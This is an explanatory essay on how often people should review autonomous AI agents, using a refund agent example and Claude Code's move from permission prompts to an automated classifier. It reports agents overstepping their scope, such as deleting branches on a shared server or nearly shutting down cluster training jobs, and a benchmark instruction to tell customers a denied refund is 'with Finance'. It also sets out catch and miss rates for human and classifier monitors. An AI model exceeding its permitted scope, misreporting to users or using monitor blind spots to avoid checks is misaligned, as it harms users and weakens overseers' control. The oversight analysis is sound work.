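# How often people should review an autonomous AI agent, and what should trigger a review

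## What is reviewed, and the three ways to schedule it

An autonomous AI agent is a software system in which an AI model, usually a large language model, works towards a goal over many steps and uses tools to act on other systems. The tools may let it search a database, run code, send an email or move money. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a message and stops, an agent runs in a loop. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, a post from the company behind the Claude models, describes a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats. The model chooses the steps as it works instead of following a list written beforehand. The work may go on for hours, or for months if the agent handles a stream of incoming cases.

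The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts of an agent that surround the model. These are the written instructions that set the agent's role and limits, the memory that carries over information from earlier work, and the tools. The guide also distinguishes an agent's action-space, the range of things it can do, from its autonomy, the degree to which it can decide how to act. Action-space depends on the agent's tools and permissions, while autonomy depends on its instructions and on how much people take part. A very autonomous agent may do little damage if it can only read public files, but an agent that can make payments needs watching even if it follows a detailed script.

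Organisations normally test and approve an agent before putting it to work. They then have to decide how often to review it and what should trigger an earlier review. In a review, a person examines an agent's action, a sample of its work, or its whole configuration, and must be able to change or stop it. Automated monitoring does not count as a review, though it often prompts one. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring together with intervention, and warns that poor design can leave people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

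### A refund agent

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle about 2,000 refund requests a week. The agent's tools are modeled on those of a simulated support desk that Mohammadi (2026) built in *trajectory-judge* to test automated checkers. The agent can look up a customer and an order, read the refund policy, check whether the order is eligible, issue a refund, pass the case to a person, and write the reply. A written procedure requires the agent to check eligibility before issuing a refund. The agent may refund up to $50 on its own, and larger refunds need approval from the finance team. One employee has time to examine forty cases a week.

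### Why one approval at launch is not enough

Even on the first day, the shop's approval rests on incomplete evidence. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* explains that testers cannot list every sequence of actions in advance, because developers build agents to handle varied tasks without step-by-step instructions. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs much more than testing single answers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how customers use the company's models as agents, adds that the model, the user and the product jointly determine how much independence an agent exercises. A test without the real users therefore cannot fully measure that independence.

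The evidence also becomes outdated as the agent drifts. Drift is any change in an agent's behaviour or reliability over time, intended or not, and it can come from any part of the system.

Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, point out that a vendor can update the model it serves without renaming it. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, describe how the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. A customer who read DeepSeek's release notes could have followed those changes. Providers can also alter hidden instructions, safety filters or the routing of requests between models, and these changes are harder to see. Abraham and Bucknall found that providers record new launches far more consistently than changes to the behaviour of an existing service.

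An agent's instructions, tools and memory can change while its model stays the same. Many agents read "skill files", text files that explain how to do a kind of task, and *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting Agents* (2026) concludes that people must evaluate a trustworthy agent again as those files change. Sometimes the agent makes the edits itself. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents that repeatedly propose and install their own updates with little human involvement. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), choosing a tool from a documented list counts as normal operation, but an agent that retrains itself on data from its use becomes a system that the original assessment did not cover. Memory that builds up across sessions and gradually changes what the agent does is harder to classify, and it calls into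 question whether assessing a system once is enough.

Finally, the users change. Chinese shopping platforms automatically approve some refund requests that meet criteria such as a price threshold, assuming that the customer's photograph shows the real goods. For *Generative AI-Enabled Refund Fraud in Chinese E-Commerce*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed merchants and platform workers who now face convincing AI-made pictures of mould on food or cracks in screens. A refund agent that handled genuine photographs well would start to pay out on false claims, even though nobody had changed its configuration.

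### What a person can review

A reviewer of the refund agent can look at a single action, a finished piece of work, or the agent's configuration and permissions, and can see different faults in each.

A single action is one step, such as paying $38 to a particular account. A reviewer who checks this step can notice that the money is about to go to the wrong customer because two customers have similar names. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) includes this kind of mix-up in its test tasks.

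A finished piece of work is the whole case, from the customer's request to the reply. How much a reviewer learns from it depends on whether she reads the result or the steps. At Mohammadi's simulated desk, if the agent refunds the correct amount but skips the eligibility check, the customer receives the same reply as when the agent follows the procedure. A reviewer who reads only requests and replies cannot find this fault. A sample of finished cases can also reveal patterns that no single case would, such as the agent paying more readily when a customer threatens a bad review.

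The configuration consists of the model version, instructions, memory, tools, permissions and spending limits. Some faults start there and recur in every case. In another task from the Eon benchmark, the operator's instructions tell the agent never to say that a refund was denied and to say instead that the request is with Finance, although nobody has sent it there. A reviewer could correct such replies one at a time for months, but reading the instructions once would show her the cause. A configuration review can also find a fault that has not yet had any effect, such as a payment limit of $500 that should be $50.

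### Before the action or after it

Approval before action means the agent must wait for a review before it acts. Review after the fact covers work already done. In the shop, the finance team approves a $200 refund before the agent pays it, while the employee with forty cases a week reads refunds that customers have already received. IMDA's guide orders human involvement in the same way, from a person who approves every action to a person who only observes an agent whose actions others may audit later. Interruption falls between the two. Someone watches the agent work and stops it when it goes wrong, which reviews the steps it has already taken and prevents the ones it has not.

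The choice matters most for irreversible actions, whose effects cannot be undone at acceptable cost once the action is complete. IMDA gives permanent deletion of data, sending messages and making payments as examples. The shop could in principle ask a customer to return a mistaken $30, but pursuing the money would cost more than $30, so the payment counts as irreversible. An email that promises a refund stays in the customer's inbox whatever the shop does next. A reviewer who finds such errors afterwards can only stop the next one and perhaps compensate somebody.

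*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends choosing where humans make decisions according to each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible, but drift limits how far a good record can justify relaxing approval, because the agent may have changed so much since then that it is effectively a different one.

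### The three schedules in one week

Fixed-interval review happens at set times, such as every two weeks. Triggered review starts when a specified event or warning sign occurs. In random review, a chance draw determines when to review or which items to cover, and the reviewed party does not know the result in advance.

To see how they differ, suppose that at noon on a Tuesday a colleague shortens the refund agent's instructions to speed up its replies. From then on, the agent skips the eligibility check in about one case in ten. The replies look normal, and no payment exceeds $50.

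Under a fixed-interval schedule, the employee opens the forty most recent cases every Friday at 10 a.m. and reads all the steps. About four of the cases should contain the fault, so she will very probably notice it, nearly three days after it began. If her colleague had made the edit at noon on a Friday, the fault would have run for almost a week. This schedule is easy to staff and to prove to an auditor, but the timing of reviews doesn't depend on what happens between Fridays.

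Under a triggered schedule, she reviews nothing until an alert arrives. The shop might set one alert for a day on which total refunds double, another for repeated failed calls to the same tool, and a third for any edit to the agent's instructions. The extra payments are far too small to set off the first alert, and no tool is failing. Only the alert on edits goes off, and it brings her in on Tuesday afternoon, sooner than any weekly review could. If the same fault had come from an unannounced change by the model's vendor, none of the three alerts would have gone off, because triggers work only for faults that somebody anticipated. Triggers also make her workload uneven. She uses none of her forty cases in a quiet week, but a wave of faked photographs could require her to review hundreds. Edits alone could keep her busy with false alarms, since *Tracking the Behavioral Trajectories of Adapting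 Agents* notes that the great majority of changes to skill files are harmless.

Under a random schedule, a computer gives every case a one-in-fifty chance of selection, and she reads the selected cases each day, again about forty a week. On average, a faulty case turns up a little under two days after the edit, but it could turn up within the hour or not until the following week. Random selection doesn't depend on predicting what will go wrong, so it covers the vendor's unannounced change as well as the colleague's edit.

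These schedules also differ in how predictable the next check is. The inspection hazard is the chance that an inspection comes in the next short period, given that none has come since the last one. With a Friday review, the hazard is zero all week and jumps to certainty on Friday morning. If the employee instead rolled a die each morning to decide whether to hold a review, the hazard would stay the same however long ago the last review was. The hazard can vary even when inspections are unannounced. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2026) studies nursing homes in the United States, where inspectors typically come unannounced but follow a predictable schedule, so a home faces little risk of a visit just after the last one. The hazard matters wherever someone can adapt to it, as an organised group of fraudulent customers could if they learned that nobody at the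 shop reads cases before Friday.

Most real schemes combine schedules. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, has predefined checkpoints for certain actions and adds reviews that start when the system detects unusual behaviour or rising cost. IMDA recommends regular audits, alert thresholds, and a list of changes that call for a new review, including model updates, modified tools and new legal requirements. Under its guide, a minor alert can wait for the next scheduled review, while a serious one may halt the agent until a person has looked. Random review is less prominent in this literature. Gaube and colleagues, for example, mention continuous, scheduled and event-driven monitoring, but not random review. The shop could use all three schedules at once, with a configuration review on the first Monday of each month, an alert on every edit, and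 a random check of a few cases each day. Approval before action fits into any of them. The finance team's approval of large refunds is a triggered review that comes before the payment, and the shop could also hold a few randomly chosen small refunds until someone had read them.

### What every schedule trades off

A review takes time and expertise, and approval before action also makes the agent and the customer wait. Reading every step of a case takes longer than reading only the reply.

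The catch rate is the share of real faults that a reviewer or automated check finds. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes measuring it by planting known bad outputs among the cases and counting how many the reviewers stop. It also suggests working out the right answers to past cases without time pressure, then comparing them with what reviewers catch under their normal load. A simpler warning sign, from *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), is that an operator never overrules a machine known to make errors, which means the operator is not reviewing its work. A high catch rate can also mislead, because a reviewer who rejected every refund would catch every fault. Mohammadi addresses this by pairing each faulty run with the clean run he made it from and checking whether the judge can tell them apart.

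Detection delay is the time between the start of a fault and its discovery. It includes the wait for the next review, any reviews that miss the fault, and the time the review takes. Zhang and Esposito studied a firm that checks an AI job interviewer roughly every two weeks. Its reviewers typically signed off their scores about a week after the interview. How long such a firm can safely wait between checks depends on how fast the agent drifts.

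The harm a fault does before someone discovers it depends on how long discovery takes, how quickly the fault causes damage, and how much of the damage someone can repair. Three days of skipped eligibility checks might cost the shop a few hundred dollars, while a wrongly set payment limit could cost much more in the same time. An agent with permission to delete customer records could do its worst damage in a minute, before any after-the-fact review could begin.

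A shop cannot improve all four quantities with the same forty cases. If it asked its employee to read eighty a week in the same hours, she would get to a faulty case sooner but have half as long to recognise it. Her catch rate would fall further because of reviewer fatigue, the drop in a reviewer's accuracy as checks accumulate.

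## Approving every action: permission prompts in a coding agent

The most frequent review schedule possible has a person review every action. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came close to this by default until August 2026. A programmer gives Claude Code a task in ordinary language, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them and runs commands on her computer. Under that default, it could read and search without asking, but before changing a file or running a command, it stopped and showed her a permission prompt with the proposed action, which she could allow or refuse. She could also tell it to stop asking about commands of that kind.

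A refused command never runs, so this schedule has no detection delay for any fault the programmer recognises. Its value depends almost entirely on the share of faults she catches.

### How programmers answer the prompts

Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reports that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August, the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. These rates alone are weak evidence of careless review, because most of what a coding agent does is harmless, such as listing a folder or running the project's tests. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of all commands. Measuring what share of dangerous commands users catch requires knowing beforehand which commands they should refuse.

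By default, the agent asked for approval before every action, but many users had turned off some or all of the prompts. An allow-rule is a line in the settings that lets a type of command run without a prompt. In June 2026, Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written such a rule for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer directly. About 5% allowed any shell command. Another 43% allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive, because a Python script can delete files or send them elsewhere. The share of users with a rule was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed altogether.

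*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), whose title refers to "YOLO mode", users' name for letting an agent act without prompts, examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. It finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the user saw a prompt that did not show what the command would do to the files. For example, a prompt for "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but whoever approves it also approves whatever the script contains.

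Programmers describe their own habits in similar terms. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the prompts carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of a fast assistant. People tend to flatter themselves in such surveys, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have grown less careful is probably higher.

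### One dangerous command among the safe ones

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to measure the catch rate directly. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was being studied. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so the dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

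The testers refused the command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. An automated classifier, a model that checks a command before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people blocked only 6 that the classifier would have allowed. The remaining 110 commands would have got past both. Adding a tester's approval to the classifier would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, a very small gain for so many interruptions.

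The testers also got worse as they went on. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This steep decline is reviewer fatigue, but shorter sessions would have recovered only a small part of what the testers missed, because even at the start they approved about five out of six dangerous commands.

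The 13.6% figure comes from more than a thousand testers, so chance alone would move it by only about two percentage points either way. The test's design is a bigger worry. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it published in the same post that announced it was replacing prompts with the classifier as the default. It also chose the commands, which the post describes only as clearly dangerous. The comparison includes no false alarm rate for either side, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported in the March post that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, which suggests that it did not simply block everything here, though that was a different test.

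The testers also had nothing of their own at stake. They worked in a practice workspace, where approving a request let them finish sooner and didn't put their jobs at risk, as approving the deletion of a company's database might for a programmer. Three-quarters of the practitioners Salerno and colleagues surveyed said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 30.8% said they are more careful at work than on personal projects. The testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful, but probably not enough to make up for the missing consequences. A careful programmer's catch rate on a live system is very likely higher than 13.6%, but we can't tell from the experiment how much higher.

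Some evidence suggests that attentive people catch dangerous actions. For the March post, Anthropic collected 52 such actions from real sessions, some of which it learned about because an employee had refused them. The company conceded in the post that its classifier was arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

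Anthropic also studied real sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, using a model to grade each one for harm. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the sessions with the classifier. This is consistent with the experiment, but users had chosen their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing different work. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the post, the programmer Willison (2026) accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps does not lead to safe behaviour, but noted that the classifier still let through 11% of the commands.

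A study with no vendor involvement found a much higher catch rate. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited people in the United States who do not work in software and had them supervise a simulated assistant through one day of email, appointments and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of those seven and approved 94.1% of the actions that the task required. They each took about 142 seconds in total, or eight seconds per decision.

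Several things made the task easier for Yan's participants. The prompts described each action in plain language, there were only 18 of them, and more than a third should have been refused. What counted as a fault was also partly a matter of taste. Thirty of the 34 participants let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome, while only seven let it post publicly that the user was travelling. The two catch rates therefore don't measure the same skill. Yan's result does establish that the 13.6% rate depends on the conditions, which were a rare dangerous command, in technical language, in a long run of safe ones. Even under Yan's easier conditions, four in ten of the unwanted actions went ahead.

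### Fatigue, habit and rare faults

Psychologists would offer at least three explanations for the testers' poor results. Habituation is the weakening of a response to something a person sees repeatedly, such as identical-looking approval boxes. Loss of vigilance is the decline of attention during a long, monotonous watch. People also tend to miss rare targets, even when they are rested and have unlimited time. Anthropic's experiment cannot separate these explanations, because with each prompt a tester had seen the same box more often, worked longer, and gathered more evidence that the prompts were harmless. Research from outside AI separates them somewhat better.

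The best field evidence on tired reviewers comes from food safety. *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (Ibanez and Toffel, 2017) uses records of 12,017 inspections, with start and end times, by 86 inspectors at 3,399 restaurants and other food businesses in Alaska, Camden County in New Jersey and Lake County in Illinois. The order of visits depends mainly on due dates and geography, so inspectors have little freedom to save the cleanest kitchens for the afternoon. Doing so would make them appear to tire even if they didn't.

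In the published version of *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, Ibanez and Toffel compared visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, controlling for the time of day, month, year and type of inspection. Inspectors cited 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, which compounds to about 11% after three hours. They also spent about 3% less time on a visit for each hour already worked, but this explains only part of the drop, because they cited fewer violations per hour on site as well. The estimated drop in critical violations, those most directly linked to illness, was smaller, at 2.86% per hour already worked, and statistically weaker.

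Inspectors also cited 5.0% fewer violations when a visit might run past their usual finishing time. These visits were shorter, but citations per hour hardly changed, so Ibanez and Toffel attribute the drop to hurry rather than tiredness. They found no sign of the drop for critical violations.

These figures are changes in citations rather than catch rates, because nobody knows how many violations the kitchens actually had. Ibanez and Toffel assume that inspectors overlook violations but do not invent them, and their interviews with inspectors supported this. If they are right, detection declined even among trained professionals who averaged fewer than two inspections a day. That decline was mild, though, while the catch rate of Anthropic's testers fell by roughly 70% within a session. Ordinary tiredness like the inspectors' seems too weak to explain such a large drop, though clicking through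 prompts is also far more monotonous than inspecting a kitchen.

The rarity of dangerous commands may matter more. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested the effect of rarity on radiologists who read breast X-rays at a hospital. Over nine months, the researchers slipped 100 old cases into the department's normal work, 50 with cancer and 50 without. Only about 0.3% of patients in such screening have cancer, and the added cases raised this to about 1%, too small an increase for the 14 radiologists to notice. Later, six of the same radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer.

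The radiologists missed 30% of the planted cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. Of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, seven were found by all six laboratory readers, so those seven were visible. The laboratory also differed from the clinic in that the readers knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on them. Evans and colleagues argue that this should, if anything, have made them less careful.

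People seem to miss rare targets because they become reluctant to report them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell a target from everything else, did not reliably change. But people demanded much more evidence before reporting a target, a threshold known as the criterion. Small studies reported the largest shifts, so the published literature probably exaggerates the size of the effect.

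The shift was larger when people learned after every answer whether they had been right. A programmer gets similar feedback all day, since each approved command that works reinforces her belief that approving is correct. This is an inference from laboratory results, and nobody seems to have tested it on permission prompts, but it would explain why catch rates fall within a session even though the danger of each command stays the same.

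Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) explain misses differently from Caruso and colleagues. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they tracked the attention of 60 people as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of displays, and they attribute most of the misses to mind wandering. The remedy depends on which explanation is right. A break might help a reviewer whose mind has wandered, but one who has stopped expecting danger needs to encounter it more often.

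Seeing rare targets more often does help people catch them, within limits. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in one display out of ten. The students became better at finding these Ts when they were also shown 50 extra displays with feedback, of which half contained a T for one group and all did for the other. In a later experiment with two kinds of target, the extra displays mainly improved detection of whichever kind they contained. Planting faults to measure a catch rate might therefore also raise it, but mainly for faults that resemble the planted ones. Becker and colleagues also list remedies that have disappointed, including making people wait before they can answer, so a countdown on the approve button would probably not solve the problem. A second reviewer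 is an alternative to planted faults. The full title of *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each case.

### When fewer prompts catch more

Even if people catch less as the prompts pile up, that alone is not enough reason for a tool to ask less often.

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in a session and one of them, equally likely to be any of the 200, is dangerous. The programmer's chance of stopping it is s × c, where s is the chance that she gets a prompt for it and c is her average catch rate over the prompts she sees. If she gets a prompt for every action, s is 1. If we simplify Anthropic's figures to a catch rate of 17% for each of the first 50 prompts and 5% for each one after that, c is (50 × 17% + 150 × 5%) / 200, or 8%.

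If the tool asks only 50 times, her catch rate rises to 17%. But if it picks those 50 actions at random, s drops to 0.25, and she stops the dangerous action only 4.25% of the time, about half as often as before. Asking about fewer actions at random wouldn't help with different numbers either, as long as her catch rate depends only on how many prompts she has already answered. The 51st prompt can't affect her answers to the first 50, and a 5% chance of catching something there is better than no chance.

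Prompting her less often stops more dangerous actions if the tool is good at choosing which actions to prompt for. With 50 prompts, a quarter as many as before, she stops s × 17% of dangerous actions, where s is the share of them that the tool includes in the prompts. This is more than the 8% she stops when prompted for every action if s exceeds 8/17, or about 47%. If the tool included 90% of the dangerous actions, she would stop 15.3%, nearly twice as many.

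The result changes if habit carries over from one session to the next. A programmer who expects 200 prompts may skim even the first. Suppose her catch rate is the same for every prompt in a session but depends on n, the number of prompts she has come to expect. Let it be 60% × e^(−n/50), where 60% is the catch rate of Yan's participants and the speed of the decline is a guess. If n of the 200 prompts are kept at random, her chance of stopping the dangerous action is (n/200) × 60% × e^(−n/50). This chance rises until n reaches 50, then falls. Under these assumptions, cutting the prompts from 200 to 50 helps even if the cut is random, because she takes each remaining prompt more seriously.

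| Prompts in a session of 200 actions | Dangerous action stopped, if only earlier prompts in the session tire her | Dangerous action stopped, if the expected number sets her attention |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 8% | 1.1% |
| 50, picked at random | 4.25% | 5.5% |
| 50, with 90% of the dangerous actions among them | 15.3% | 19.9% |

Real programmers are probably somewhere between the two columns. The first assumption predicts the fall from 17% to 5% within a session. The second fits better with the low starting point of 17% and with the practitioners who told Salerno and colleagues that they had grown less careful over time. Workarounds also count against constant prompting. If constant prompting led programmers to run a quarter of sessions in bypass mode, where they stop nothing, the 8% in the first column would drop to 6%, and a filter would break even at 35%.

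Yan's study partly tests whether cutting prompts helps, and its results are discouraging. In one group, a model approved eight harmless actions on its own and left ten to the participant, including all seven that went too far, so s was equal to 1. Yet participants in this group blocked 53.9% of those seven actions, no better than the 59.6% blocked by people who answered all 18 prompts. This is probably because 18 prompts are too few to tire people, so removing eight of them didn't make participants more attentive.

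A third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. These participants saw about 11 prompts each, and their blocking rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of participants who reviewed each action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions that went too far, compared with 40% among people without rules, so asking less often did not by itself make people more selective. Yan did not design the study to explain this difference, but feeling already protected may have played a part.

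### Approving a plan

A tool can also prompt users less often if each approval covers more work. Claude Code can write a plan for a whole task and wait for approval before starting. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of the prompts for single actions.

The 39% rejection rate doesn't measure how often users catch unsafe plans. A user can reject a safe plan because she would rather solve the problem another way, or because the plan made her notice that she described the task badly. *Waypoint* (2026), a proposal for planning with coding agents, reports that engineers approved 82% of plans in another system, which requires them to approve a list of intended changes before any coding starts. Still, people who reject two plans in five are evidently reading them and forming an opinion. A user sees a plan once per task, in ordinary language, while she is thinking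 about what she wants, whereas a permission prompt interrupts her in the middle of something else for a decision about one line of code.

A plan is also suited to catching problems that single prompts hide. An agent might read a customer list, write it to a file and upload the file. Each action looks reasonable alone, but together they transfer data in a way the user had forbidden. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that reviewers cannot see this when they approve actions one at a time, and that a complete log reveals it only if they piece the steps together. The paper tests a display that restates the user's request and shows the combined effect of the actions. Reviewers who used it made fewer unsafe approvals and decided faster than those given the same evidence as a log, although the sample was too small to be sure of the difference in approvals.

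An agent may depart from a plan, which is a weakness that permission prompts don't have. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found in interviews that developers already work out goals and requirements with their agents before handing over a task. But *Waypoint* describes some participants who assumed that the agent had followed the plan and put less effort into checking the code. A list of steps also doesn't show which steps rest on a guess.

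One of the incidents in Anthropic's internal log shows both problems. A user asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning outdated copies of a project's code. The agent listed the branches on the shared server that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, though the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. A plan that read "find old branches and delete them" would have sounded like what she had asked for. A prompt with the delete command would have shown her a pattern of symbols. To catch the mistake, she needed to see which branches would be deleted and that they were on a server other people were using.

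## Calling a person only on a warning sign: coding agents after August 2026

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode, a classifier handles the permission prompts that the programmer used to answer, so a person reviews actions only when a warning appears instead of approving each one. This can fail if no warning appears when the agent does something dangerous, or if so many appear that people stop reading them.

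### The classifier and its fallback rule

According to Anthropic's March post, the agent can still read and search files without the classifier checking, and it can now also edit files inside the project folder, where the programmer can inspect and undo the edits later. The classifier checks all other actions, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

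It works in two stages. The first is fast, answers yes or no, and leans towards blocking. If it would block an action, a slower second stage reasons about the action and makes the final decision. In Anthropic's March test, the two stages together blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions, compared with 8.5% for the first stage alone. But adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, in a set of 52 from real sessions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

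When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way rather than work around the block. Claude Code goes back to asking a person for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in one session. If the agent is running unattended, Claude Code ends the run instead.

False alarms alone will rarely trigger this rule. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, twenty false blocks would take about 5,000 harmless actions. Three in a row would be very unlikely if the errors were independent, although an agent that needs a particular command may propose several versions and have them all blocked. The rule therefore mostly catches agents that keep attempting something the classifier blocks. Its drawback is that a block on a destructive action counts no more towards the limit than a mistaken block on a harmless one. In one session at Anthropic, for example, the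 classifier stopped an agent from shutting down processes on a large computing cluster, which would have destroyed hundreds of processors' worth of training work.

Auto mode has spread quickly since August. According to the product's current documentation, Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code start in auto mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. In October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow on the same individual and team plans. Ganglani (2026), in *Claude Code 2.0 New Rules*, warned programmers that an update could change their team's oversight without anyone noticing. Users who had already set a different default keep it. For everyone else, the update changes who reviews the agent's commands, which is a good reason to review the configuration.

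### The agent's questions

Besides the automated check, a person can be brought in when the agent stops to ask a question or when someone watching interrupts it. Anthropic measured both in its February 2026 study of agent autonomy. The data came from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed, so users who switched on full auto-approval had no classifier checking the agent's actions.

Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. This suggests that the model can recognize its own uncertainty to some degree. But most of its stops had little to do with danger. It stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to get diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval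 for an action in 11%. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may ask needless questions or stop at the wrong moments.

An agent's questions matter most when the user has left something unsaid, because an automated checker can't enforce a limit that nobody has stated. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested the checkers in Claude Code and two rival products, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code. The agents had to do jobs such as deleting old files, but the requests often did not state whose files they could delete. The checkers approved between 54% and 93% of the actions that went beyond the permitted scope, and blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted ones. When the researchers added the scope to the request, the checkers approved only 8% to 26% of the out-of-scope actions. The samples were small, with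 24 out-of-scope actions for Claude Code, but for 132 of the 143 such actions across the three products, neither the request nor anything the agent had looked up contained the rule that the action broke.

An agent's question protects the user only if the agent waits for an answer. *Claude Code* (Alders, 2026) describes a release of 1 July 2026 that let the agent carry on if nobody replied within 60 seconds. A programmer who was away from her desk for longer than that would have missed her chance to decide. Anthropic now says that no mode automatically approves the agent's question tool.

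### Skilled monitoring or mere trust

The February study's figures on interruptions can be read in two ways. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was more than 40%. Interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

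Anthropic interprets this as skilled monitoring. New users approve each step and so have little need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when it goes wrong. This reading fits the survey in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), in which 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task, chosen a poor approach or changed more than they had asked for.

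The other reading is that people come to trust the agent and stop looking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users don't interrupt more than 90% of the agent's turns. Most of the developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* never looked at the agent's reasoning while it worked, and many relied on checking the final output, though they mostly gave it small tasks. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder work.

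The rise in interruptions could come entirely from the change of mode. For example, users at every level of experience might interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't. If auto-approval then grew from 20% to 40% of the work, interruptions would rise from 5% to 9%, as they did in the study, without anyone becoming more skilled or watchful. Separate interruption rates for each mode, at each level of experience, would show whether this happened.

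Both readings probably describe some users. Given the data, people who auto-approve very likely look at what the agent is doing at least sometimes, but the data don't show that they step in at dangerous moments. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping the agent from doing damage was not among the five most common reasons.

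Auto mode also makes it easier not to watch. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's own site, reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. One engineer Vorwerck interviewed, at the self-driving company Nuro, runs three or four sessions at once and once left an agent working from 10 p.m. until 5 a.m. While he sleeps, only the automated check keeps working, and any question from the agent waits until morning.

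### Harm in flagged sessions

In the flagged sessions that Anthropic graded, serious unrequested harm was more common under manual approval (6.3%) than in auto mode (2.4%). The sessions were from May and June 2026 and came only from accounts that had opted in to this use of their data. Anthropic graded severity from 0 to 10, with 0 for overwriting a scratch file, 7 for deleting rows from a live database and 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action, again from 0 to 10.

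The two percentages count unrequested harm of severity 7 or more, but manual approval did worse at every level tested.

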